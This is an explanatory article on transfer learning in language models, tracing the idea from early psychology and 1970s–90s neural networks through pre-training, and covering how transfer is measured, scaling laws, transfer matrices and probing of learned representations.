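# Transfer Learning and Learned Representations in Language Models: Why Transferred Capabilities Are Hard to Predict

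## How language models are trained and where transfer learning came from

Transfer learning means using what a learner acquired on one task to do better on another. In machine learning, the learner is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The term refers to the technique of training a network where data is plentiful and reusing it where data is scarce. It also refers to the effect, called transfer, which is any change, good or bad, that training on one task causes in performance on another.

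Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely almost entirely on transfer. Developers first train them to predict text, and the resulting models can translate, summarise and write programs without having been trained on each task separately. Later training on one kind of task often changes performance on others, and developers frequently find out whether that performance improved or worsened only by testing afterwards.

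### Next-token prediction

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. Given the tokens "The capital of France is", the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's and mixes in information from earlier in the text, so the vector at "is" can reflect both "capital" and "France". These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and they differ for every sentence. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how each layer computes its vectors. Large models have many billions of weights, which stay the same until someone trains the model again.

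Training needs a score, and for text prediction the score is the loss: how improbable the model found the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6, that token adds about 0.5 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6.

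Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight, it computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of text, then nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this over a huge number of batches. Because the same weights process every text, training on one text can affect how the model handles others. A nudge that helps with a sentence about France, for example, also slightly changes what the model computes for other sentences.

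### Which kinds of training change the weights

In pre-training, the first and largest phase, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text well but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions, because a question in a document is often followed by another question.

Developers then adapt the base model. In fine-tuning, they continue gradient descent on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the weights so that highly rewarded answers become more probable. Everything after pre-training is called post-training, and all of it changes the weights.

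Learning from examples in the prompt does not change a model's weights. If someone types "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:", a capable model continues with "maison" because it can infer from the two examples that the task is translation into French. The examples affect only the model's activations, so their effect ends when they are removed. The model's knowledge of French was already in the weights from pre-training.

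### An older dispute about people

Psychologists argued about transfer long before anyone trained a neural network. The nineteenth-century doctrine of formal discipline held that the mind consists of general faculties such as attention, memory and reasoning, and that exercising a faculty in one subject strengthens it for all subjects. On this view, schoolchildren should study Latin because it improves their reasoning about anything else.

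Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested the doctrine. Five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s* until they were much better at it. Before and after, the experimenters tested them on other letter pairs, misspelled words and similar tasks. The gain did not carry over in full, as it should have if practice had trained a general power of observation. Accuracy improved most on the pairs *s–p* and *e–r*, each of which shares a letter with the practised pair. On pages with different type and line lengths, accuracy got worse even for *e–r*. Speed carried over better than accuracy, which the experimenters attributed to habits of eye movement that both tasks used. The pattern fits their explanation that practice on one task improves another only as far as the two have elements in common. Thorndike later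 gave the example that "addition improves multiplication because multiplication is largely addition". Five subjects is very few, though, and Thorndike and Woodworth themselves warned against relying on individual records.

*Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, a history of this research, describes an early experiment that was difficult for the common-elements theory to explain. In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd had boys throw darts at an underwater target, which refraction made appear out of place. He explained refraction to half of them. The explanation made no real difference at first, but when Judd changed the depth of the water, the boys who had heard it did considerably better than the others. They carried over a principle rather than a habit of aiming. A principle could also count as an element, though, in which case the disagreement is mostly about how abstract the shared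 elements can be.

The same history, however, describes a 1980 experiment in which most people didn't use a solution they had already learned unless they were given a hint. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people memorise a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups down many roads at once, then gave them a medical problem with the same solution (many weak rays converging on a tumour). When told that an earlier story might help, 92% solved it, compared with 20% without the hint.

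Evidence for broad transfer in people has stayed weak. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training and found small to moderate benefits for children's other abilities, but the benefits were smaller in higher-quality experiments. The paper concluded that transfer to distant skills rarely happens.

None of this settles the question for language models, which learn from far more varied material than a course of chess lessons, but the same two explanations are possible. If a model gets better at mathematics after training on computer code, the code may have strengthened a general reasoning ability, or code and mathematics may share particular skills, such as keeping track of variables.

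### Recycled networks, 1976 to 1997

In 1976, Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi published what seems to be the first paper on transfer in neural networks. Later researchers commonly dated the subject to the early 1990s, and Bozinovski described the early work again to correct them in *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976* (2020).

The tiny network took letters as 7 by 5 grids of on-or-off pixels and kept one set of weights per letter. A letter's score was the sum of its weights at the lit pixels, minus a threshold, and the network's answer was the letter with the highest score. Whenever the network got an image wrong, the teacher added that image to the weights of the correct letter: $w_k \leftarrow w_k + x$. A second task began with the weights from the first, so earlier learning gave the network a head start or a handicap in the scores, which one could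 measure by counting corrections.

Without prior training, the network needed 12 corrections to learn E, F and T, mostly because F lies entirely inside E. It needed only 3 after learning A, B and T. The first experiments also contained negative transfer, where earlier learning makes a new task harder. A and B took 2 corrections without prior training but 8 after the network had learned E and F. A person looking at the letters could not have predicted which pairing would help. In a larger experiment, learning one computer terminal's alphabet cut the corrections needed for another's from 135 to 48. This transfer was easier to explain, because 16 of the 26 letters were identical on the two machines.

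By the early 1990s, neural networks had hidden layers, which sit between the input and output, and Lorien Pratt asked how to reuse trained ones. The obvious method is to copy a trained network's weights and continue training on a new task. In *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, Pratt tried this on seven tasks, including adapting a vowel recogniser from female to male speakers and a heart-disease classifier from Hungarian to Swiss patients. The copied networks ended up significantly worse than networks that started from random weights.

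In Pratt's explanation, each hidden unit draws a boundary through the data, and training on the source task tends to leave that boundary with large weights. The update rule contains a factor $y(1-y)$, where $y$ is the unit's activation, and large weights push this factor towards zero, so a boundary in the wrong place for the new task barely moves. To fix this, Pratt measured how well each old boundary separated the new data, then kept the weights of useful boundaries large and shrank the rest. Networks prepared this way matched the final accuracy of randomly initialized networks and learned faster on six of the seven tasks. In one small demonstration, the network with copied weights took about 3,100 passes through the data, the randomly initialized network about 600 and the rescaled network 390. Whether earlier training helped or hurt depended partly on the size of the weights, which is unrelated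 to how similar two tasks look.

Sebastian Thrun's *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* studied learning from very little data. The task was to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one image of each. Methods with no earlier training got about 60% right, where guessing gives 50%. Three methods that had first learned from images of five other objects, including a hat and a hammer, got about 75%. One of these learned an encoding that placed images of the same object close together, which stays useful for new objects. The advantage was much smaller with 20 training images, when ordinary training reached 88.4% and the best transfer method reached 90.8%.

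Rich Caruana trained related tasks at the same time instead of in sequence. The main example in *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) was a network that chose a steering direction from a simulated strip of road. Caruana gave it eight extra outputs, such as the positions of the road's edges, all fed by one shared hidden layer. With the same training images, steering error was 16% lower than in the best single-task network and 28% lower than in the average one, though two of the nine tasks did not improve.

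Thrun had also tested this sort of joint training, but it barely helped (62% against 60%). This may be because his extra tasks involved other objects in other pictures, while Caruana's involved more facts about the same images. Both experiments relied on the hidden layer forming a representation that could serve several tasks. A representation is a pattern of internal activity that later computation uses.

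### From word vectors to whole networks

All of these experiments needed labelled examples for the source task, and labels cost money. Training a model to predict the next word in plain text doesn't require anyone to add labels, because the text already contains the correct word.

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, exploited this at scale. One of their two methods takes a word and predicts the words around it, up to ten on either side. Training gives every word in the vocabulary a vector, and words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Adding and subtracting these vectors can also solve analogies. The vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is nearest to "Queen", and in a companion paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus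 "France" is nearest to "Paris". The method is somewhat less reliable than these examples suggest. On a test of nearly 20,000 analogies, with the words in each question excluded as answers, it got 55% of those about meaning and 59% of those about grammar right, in a comparison where all the models were trained on the same 320 million words.

The vectors took little computation to produce and were easy to share. Developers could use them as the first layer of a translation system or sentiment classifier, but still had to train the remaining layers from scratch. Each word also had only one vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money.

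Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Contextualized Word Representations*, removed that second limit with ELMo. They pre-trained one language model to read forwards and another to read backwards, and used the internal activations of both as word vectors, so that a word's vector depended on its whole sentence. Adding ELMo to existing systems improved the best results on six language tasks, including question answering. According to *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models for Challenging Text Classification* (2024), ELMo's first layer was better for identifying parts of speech and its second for distinguishing a word's senses. ELMo still mainly supplied inputs to other networks, which were built separately for each task.

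That arrangement disappeared within about two years.

| System | What it learned to predict in pre-training | What a new task still required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ELMo (2018, Allen Institute for AI) | the next word and the previous word | a separate network, with ELMo's activations as input |
| ULMFiT (2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder) | the next word | fine-tuning the whole network, with a new classifier on top |
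| GPT (2018, OpenAI) | the next token | fine-tuning the whole network, with a small new output layer |
| BERT (2018, Google) | hidden tokens, from the text on both sides | fine-tuning the whole network, with a small new output layer |
| T5 (2019, Google) | missing stretches of text | fine-tuning only, since every answer is itself text |
| GPT-3 (2020, OpenAI) | the next token | a prompt |

With ULMFiT, GPT and BERT, people reused the entire network. Pre-training a model once and adapting it to many tasks became standard, so a research group with a few thousand labelled examples could start from a model that had cost someone else a great deal to train. GPT and BERT also used the transformer, a design introduced in 2017 that lets each layer use information directly from any visible position in the text and trains efficiently on large amounts of hardware. T5 removed the last task-specific part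 of the design by treating translation, classification and summarising all as generating output text from input text, with the same network design and the same loss. Fine-tuning still gave each task its own version of the weights.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. It could translate, answer trivia questions or do simple arithmetic from an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Smaller fine-tuned models still beat it on many benchmarks, but GPT-3 was new because one model could attempt all of them, as well as tasks its developers had never considered.

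Current general models keep that core and add a long post-training stage. Developers pre-train a transformer on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, often finishing with more carefully selected text. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning. Some of the reward comes from human preferences, usually through a second model trained to imitate them, and some from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Everyone then uses the same weights, and most users adapt the model only through their prompts. Unlike Pratt, who could name the source and target task of every experiment in advance, the developer of a general model knows what it was trained on but has no complete list of targets, since any task a user can describe in a prompt may become one.

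## What counts as transfer and how it is measured

The standard definition of transfer learning assumes a known source and a known target. *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) describes the source and the target each by a domain and a task. A domain is a set of possible inputs with a probability distribution over them, $P(X)$. A task is a set of possible labels with a rule that links them to inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$. Transfer learning uses knowledge from the source domain and task to better learn the target rule, where the domains differ, the tasks differ, or both do. When neither differs, the problem is ordinary machine learning.

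Pratt's vowel recogniser, for example, had one task (naming vowels) in two domains (female and male speakers). A filter that learns to detect spam and then urgent messages in the same inbox has two tasks in one domain. Only performance on the target matters, and the definition does not imply that if A helps with B, then B helps with A.

### Where pre-training strains the definition

For a language model, every task is next-token prediction, so translation and arithmetic have the same set of inputs and the same set of labels, and differ only in which texts are likely to come up. Pre-training data contains some of nearly every kind of text. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, the pre-training distribution is a weighted sum

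$$P_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j P_j$$

where each $P_j$ is one source of text and $\alpha_j$ is its share. If law exams make up a millionth of the total, it is unclear whether a law exam is a new domain for the model.

Researchers sometimes train a toy model so they can be sure that test inputs are new to it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained one from scratch on stories written by GPT-4, then tested it on stories with typos, because the training stories should contain almost none.

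For a general model, it is more useful to compare two versions that differ only in whether they trained on the source $S$:

$$\text{transfer}(S \to T) = \text{score}_T(\text{with } S) - \text{score}_T(\text{without } S)$$

The target $T$ must differ from $S$ but doesn't have to be new to the model. In fine-tuning, the version without $S$ is the model before fine-tuning. In pre-training, it is either a model with random initial weights or a model from a second pre-training run that leaves out $S$, which takes far more compute. The score is also part of the definition. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the prompt format, the scoring rule and the judge as parts of the target distribution. A model can gain points on $T$ merely by putting its answers in the form the scorer accepts.

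### Gains that look like transfer

A model that trains on half of a set of logic puzzles and then solves the other half has generalised in the ordinary sense. If it solves a puzzle because it was in the training data, it may only have memorised the answer. Neither is transfer, but nobody can find out which of these happened by reading the training data, which contains trillions of tokens.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates" of test items, which are training items with different wording whose solution is enough to solve the test item. It found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. None of the standard filters that developers use to keep test items out of training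 data removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the duplicated half and the unseen half, but stayed flat on a related test built from detective stories. Training on texts that resembled MuSR items without duplicating them barely changed accuracy, so the shared topic did not produce the gain. The flat score on the detective stories is weaker evidence, because Olmo 3 got only 28% there, compared with about 24% for guessing, and the test may have been too hard to show any transfer. Even so, a gain on unseen items from the same benchmark is not enough to show transfer. A convincing test needs problems that don't share the source's template and that the model can at least partly solve.

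Learning from examples in a prompt is easier to distinguish from transfer because it doesn't change the model's weights. It is also a good control. If three examples in the prompt raise a score as much as training on another task did, the training may only have taught the model what kind of answer the test expects.

### When maths training only makes answers longer

Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics, its score on law questions rises, and the only reason is that it now writes longer answers. Whether this counts as transfer matters in practice, because answer length alone can move a law score. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a small model to write answers of a requested length. The reward was

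$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n_{\text{requested}} - n_{\text{written}}|$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $n$ counts tokens. They then tested the model on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with requests ranging from 512 to 3,600 tokens. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length, although the weights were identical throughout. On MMLU, a test that depends more on factual knowledge, the relationship was weaker.

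The developer's case counts as transfer under the with-and-without comparison, because training on mathematics caused the change in the law score. But the model learned to write more, and the higher score doesn't show that it learned anything about law or argument. The developer might have got the same gain by asking the original model for longer answers. Comparing the two models on answers of equal length would test this.

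Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a control of this kind in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They copied a block of layers from models trained for reasoning into ordinary chat models, which on average improved the chat models' mathematics and lengthened their answers. To test whether longer answers alone would help as much, they forced five unmodified chat models to continue whenever they stopped early. On one set of 87 problems, the copied layers helped more than forced continuation in three models, but in the other two the shorter of two forced lengths worked better. On harder competition problems, the copied layers helped more in four models, and the fifth scored near zero in every condition. Length alone seems to be enough in some models but not in others.

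Training on mathematics doesn't always lengthen answers, either. In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning on 100 mathematics problems shortened answers to held-out problems, as did training on 100 programming problems. *LegalOne* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on legal data alone improved general reasoning, and attributes this to the logic that law and mathematics share. Longer answers could also explain the improvement, so the same control is relevant here.

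### Effective data transferred

Score differences are hard to compare across tests, since five points may be a lot on one and little on another. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) proposed measuring transfer in units of data instead. It estimated how much more Python code a model would need to perform as well without pre-training on English text.

They trained transformers of many sizes from random weights on varying amounts of Python and recorded the loss on unseen Python. They then took models pre-trained on text, fine-tuned them on $D_F$ characters of Python and recorded the loss again. For each of these, they worked out how much Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. Subtracting $D_F$, the Python that the fine-tuned model actually received, gives the effective data transferred, $D_T$. When target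 data was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

$$D_T = k \cdot D_F^{\alpha} \cdot N^{\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, and for transfer from text to Python $k = 19{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$. A model with ten times the parameters gets $10^{0.38} \approx 2.4$ times as much effective data from the same text. Ten times as much Python fine-tuning data raises $D_T$ by a factor of $10^{0.18} \approx 1.5$. Hernandez and colleagues read a small $\alpha$ as a sign that the source is close to the target. They meant closeness in one direction only and did not measure transfer from Python to English.

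For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times (3 \times 10^5)^{0.18} \times (4 \times 10^7)^{0.38} \approx 19{,}000 \times 9.7 \times 774 \approx 1.4 \times 10^8$$

Pre-training on text was equivalent to about 140 million characters of Python, or 470 times the fine-tuning data. The researchers' measured curves show a multiplier of about 1,000 for the same model, so the formula is only accurate to within a factor of about two here. With 3 million characters of Python for fine-tuning, $D_T$ rises to about 215 million, but that is only 70 times the fine-tuning data, so the relative benefit of pre-training is greatest when fine-tuning data is scarce.

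Web text contains some Python, which could have produced the whole effect. To check, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3% of the pre-training text, about the amount that would have explained how well larger models predicted Python before any fine-tuning. If stray code had been responsible, this should have doubled the effective data. The added Python multiplied the effective data by 4.5, so most of the original effect came from the text itself.

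The formula fails when target data is plentiful. Among models with a million parameters trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, those that had been pre-trained did worse than those trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, and it resembles what happened to Pratt's copied networks, whose old boundaries barely moved. With a positive $k$, the formula can't give a negative $D_T$, so it doesn't cover negative transfer.

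This experiment would be hard to repeat on a current general model because pre-training now includes a lot of Python. The unit of measurement, effective data, has remained more useful than the constants. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) still converts losses into effective data, and *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the formula to estimate how much each domain in a fine-tuning mixture benefits from the rest of the mixture.

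### The transfer gap

The 2021 formula has no term for the amount of pre-training. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied that amount and kept the model size fixed at 2.8 billion parameters. Barnett took 15 versions of one model, saved at different points in its pre-training, and fine-tuned each on small samples from five datasets. The law that Barnett fitted, which Mikami and colleagues had proposed for images in 2021, gives the loss after $p$ steps of pre-training and fine-tuning on $f$ data points:

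$$L(p, f) = (A \cdot p^{-\alpha} + G) \cdot f^{-\beta} + E$$

The exponents here are not the ones in the earlier formula. $E$ is the loss that no training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. More fine-tuning data shrinks the rest of the loss through the factor $f^{-\beta}$. Inside the brackets, more pre-training shrinks $A \cdot p^{-\alpha}$ towards zero but does not change $G$, the transfer gap, whose contribution to the loss only fine-tuning data can reduce.

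The table sets Barnett's fitted gaps beside what remained of the pre-training term at the last saved version, after 143,000 steps.

| Fine-tuning data | $G$ | $A \cdot p^{-\alpha}$ at the end of pre-training | $E$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encyclopedia of a fictional universe | 2.57 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.10 | 1.37 |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 0.13 | 1.37 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.01 | 2.68 |
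| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1.76 |

For the fictional encyclopedia, unlimited further pre-training on the same data would reduce the bracketed term by only about 2%, while ten times as much fine-tuning data would reduce the whole product by about a quarter.

A cat's genome is nothing like English, yet its gap is less than half that of a statistics textbook. Barnett attributes this to the genome being almost random to the model, as the high $E$ suggests, which leaves little to learn from any source. A string of random digits would have a small gap for the same reason. Prior exposure doesn't explain the order of the gaps either, because the Enron emails were in the pre-training data but have a much larger gap than the mathematics papers, which came out after that data was collected. A small $G$ can mean that pre-training taught most of what the target requires, or that the target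 contains little to learn.

The two laws also disagree with each other. If one sets Barnett's loss with pre-training equal to the loss without it and solves for the data, pre-training multiplies the fine-tuning data by

$$\left(\frac{A + G}{A \cdot p^{-\alpha} + G}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This value does not depend on $f$, whereas Hernandez and colleagues found that the multiplier falls as fine-tuning data grows. The value also exceeds $10^{16}$ with the encyclopedia's constants, which is absurd. Barnett's law may describe the later stages of pre-training well, but it can't replace a comparison with models trained from scratch.

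Later measurements support the idea of a limit but not the exact formula. *EvoLM* (2025) tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, pre-trained on up to 320 billion tokens. Beyond roughly 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, additional general pre-training stopped reliably improving the models' later training in a specific domain, and on some tasks it worsened the results. A transfer gap would explain why the gains level off but not why results get worse, since the loss in Barnett's formula can only fall as $p$ grows. *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies adapting English and Arabic models to French, includes candidate laws in which longer pre-training makes each extra piece of target data less useful, an effect that Barnett's fixed $\beta$ rules out.

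What goes into pre-training also matters. Hernandez and colleagues had found the same $\beta$ whether the source was all text or half code in other programming languages, and took it to depend only on the target and the type of model. But the exponent on the amount of training data does vary with the source. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026), a single data exponent accounted for only 17% of the variation in loss on a programming test, and loss fell more slowly with data when the mixture lacked code or mathematics. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) also reports shifting exponents in particle physics, and *ATLAS* (2025) got a better fit by giving individual languages their own transfer terms. Changing the pre-training data might therefore shrink a gap that remains after more pre-training. Consistent with this, *The Finetuner's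 Fallacy* (2026) found that smaller models can match larger fine-tuned ones if developers mix the target domain's data into pre-training.

### A transfer matrix

Both laws describe loss on one target at a time, while a developer usually wants to know how fine-tuning affects many abilities. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on every task. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, a small base model from Meta, and nine copies of it, each fine-tuned on one dataset. Part of the resulting matrix appears below, as changes in percentage points from the base model's accuracy.

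| Fine-tuned on | Maths word problems | Code | Flipkart reviews | Amazon reviews | IMDB film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Base model's accuracy) | 9.8% | 21.6% | 63.6% | 31.8% | 51.5% |
| Worked maths problems | +35.2 | −1.1 | −17.5 | −10.2 | −1.8 |
| Bare arithmetic | +3.6 | +0.1 | −5.7 | −6.4 | +1.6 |
| Code | +9.4 | +7.8 | +7.4 | −3.7 | −0.3 |
| Flipkart reviews | +4.8 | +0.3 | +29.1 | +6.9 | +25.7 |
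| Amazon reviews | +3.2 | +0.9 | −23.6 | +29.5 | +17.6 |
| IMDB reviews | +3.0 | +0.6 | +22.0 | −0.4 | +40.0 |

Transfer is often asymmetric. Training on code helped with word problems, but training on worked maths problems slightly hurt code. Asymmetry also appeared between two tasks that both involve judging whether an online shop's reviews are favourable. Training on Flipkart reviews improved results on Amazon reviews, but training on Amazon reviews lowered the Flipkart score by 23.6 points. One likely reason is that the Amazon labels run from one to five stars, while the Flipkart labels are positive, neutral and negative.

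Krishna and colleagues also measured how similar the datasets were in style and meaning, but neither measure predicted the gains on word problems. MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, was very similar to the maths data but didn't help, while the Flipkart reviews helped despite being very different in style. The researchers put more weight on incidental properties of the source data, such as answer length. They suggest that one reason code helped more than bare arithmetic is that its answers are closer in length to those of word problems. That is only a correlation, and code differs from arithmetic drills in many other ways.

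Their evidence on class balance is stronger because they changed the balance deliberately. About 81% of the Flipkart reviews are positive. When the researchers raised the negative share of the training data to half, accuracy on IMDB fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. The model trained on the balanced data classified too many film reviews as negative. It may have learned that long reviews are negative, which is true on Flipkart but not on IMDB.

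Some of the large gains are weak evidence of a better understanding of sentiment. A program that labelled every Flipkart review "positive" would score about 81%, and training on IMDB raised the model's score only to 85.6%. A smaller Llama model scored 91% without fine-tuning, using three examples in its prompt. Much of the 22-point gain could therefore come from answering in the expected form. The matrix is good evidence that hidden properties of the data affect scores, but it doesn't reliably show which abilities support which.

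A matrix for one model may not hold for another, either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. On those tasks, a prediction based only on the descriptions of the source and target tasks could not have been right for both models. The training method also matters. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on worked examples often harmed performance on tasks outside reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly did not.

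Whether transfer is positive or negative can depend on the measure, even when the model, source and target are fixed. When Cheng and colleagues tested Gemma on a puzzle called BoxNet, the mathematics training reduced the number of puzzles it solved on a single attempt but increased the number it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The training therefore made Gemma worse for a user who takes the first answer but better for a developer who can generate a thousand answers and check them automatically.

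## What a learned representation is and how it could carry an ability between tasks

The usual explanation for transfer is that the two tasks share a representation inside the model, though a transfer matrix can't show what they share. If a model encodes a variable's current value in the same way when it reads code and when it reads a word problem, training that improves the encoding on code should help with both. This is Thorndike's theory of common elements applied to neural networks, except that researchers can inspect a network to look for the elements.

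### Present, readable and used

Information about a property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable, is *present* in a layer's activations $h$ if some function of $h$, however complicated, could recover it. This is the weakest claim about what $h$ represents, and it is nearly always true in early layers, because they still encode the words of the review. By the same standard, information about the product is present in the activations for "37 × 48" before the model has done any arithmetic.

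A stronger claim is that the property is *readable*. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. The most common kind computes a weighted sum,

$$p(\text{favourable}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A weighted sum can't do much computation of its own, so if the probe succeeds, the earlier layers have probably done most of the work.

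A representation can contain information that a classifier trained on it fails to use. In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) applied reversible changes of coordinates to the activations of an image network and then trained a new classifier on them. The classifier scored 0.41 when every image had the same change of coordinates, but 0.015 when the change varied from image to image. Undoing each image's change restored the score to 0.41, so no information had been lost.

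The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the property, so that its later computation would change if the encoding changed. This must be true for the encoding to be a representation, in the sense of a pattern that later computation uses. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar requirement from the philosophy of mind. If a horse in poor light triggers the activity that a dog normally triggers, correlation alone can't determine whether that activity stands for dogs alone or for both dogs and badly lit horses. They argue that it also depends on how later processing uses the activity.

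A probe can detect a property in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property. Suppose a layer has only two activations, $h_1$, which is positive for favourable reviews, and $h_2$, which is positive for long ones. The model's verdict is $3h_1 + 0h_2$. A probe with weights $(0, 1)$ identifies long reviews perfectly, although length has no effect on the verdict. If favourable reviews in the probe's training data tend to be long, a probe for sentiment may also put its weight on $h_2$ and still score well.

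Probes sometimes succeed even on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to cases where probing and several other standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study whose standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.) A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a baseline, such as the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

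### Changing the activations

To test for use, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether the output changes. In the example of the reviews, moving $h_1$ from 1 to −1 moves the verdict from 3 to −3, while no change to $h_2$ does anything. Ablation removes whatever part of $h$ lies along a direction $u$ of length 1:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Steering adds a multiple of $u$ instead. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, for example from a question it answered correctly into one it got wrong.

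In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes on 800 problems to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly, then applied each probe to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, but removing (ablating) the directions they relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the procedure. Usama and Chang concluded that the models encode correctness without using it. The evidence for this is somewhat weak. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probes had found little to remove. The models might also hold the same information along other directions. Still, the ablation had a smaller effect than one would have expected from the probe's result alone.

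Interventions can also mislead. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that replacing the activation at the first position of a prompt ruined the text that followed, because the activation there is unusually large almost regardless of content. A broken output is therefore not evidence that the model was using a particular fact. A good control is to insert something irrelevant in the same place and compare the effects.

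### Features and superposition

Researchers usually break a representation down into features, each modelled as a direction in the space of activations:

$$h \approx \sum_i c_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the unit-length direction of feature $i$, and $c_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. For any one input, nearly all the $c_i$ are zero. Analogies that can be solved by adding and subtracting word vectors were an early sign of this structure. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, treat features as attributes, so two objects have similar representations if they share many attributes.

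A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may need far more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that models fit in the extra features by letting their directions overlap. Three features can share a plane if they point 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, then $h = (1, 0)$ and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later layer that ignores negative values correctly detects only feature 1. If features 1 and 2 are both active, $h = (0.5, 0.87)$ and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer still detects both, at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel to $(0, 0)$ and the layer detects none of them. Superposition therefore works only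 if few features are active at once. With thousands of dimensions, directions can be much closer to perpendicular, so many more features fit with less interference.

In this example all three features affect the first coordinate. If that coordinate is a neuron, a single unit of the network, it responds to unrelated things. In the best-known real case, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. To separate such mixtures, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Like some other methods, sparse autoencoders have also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

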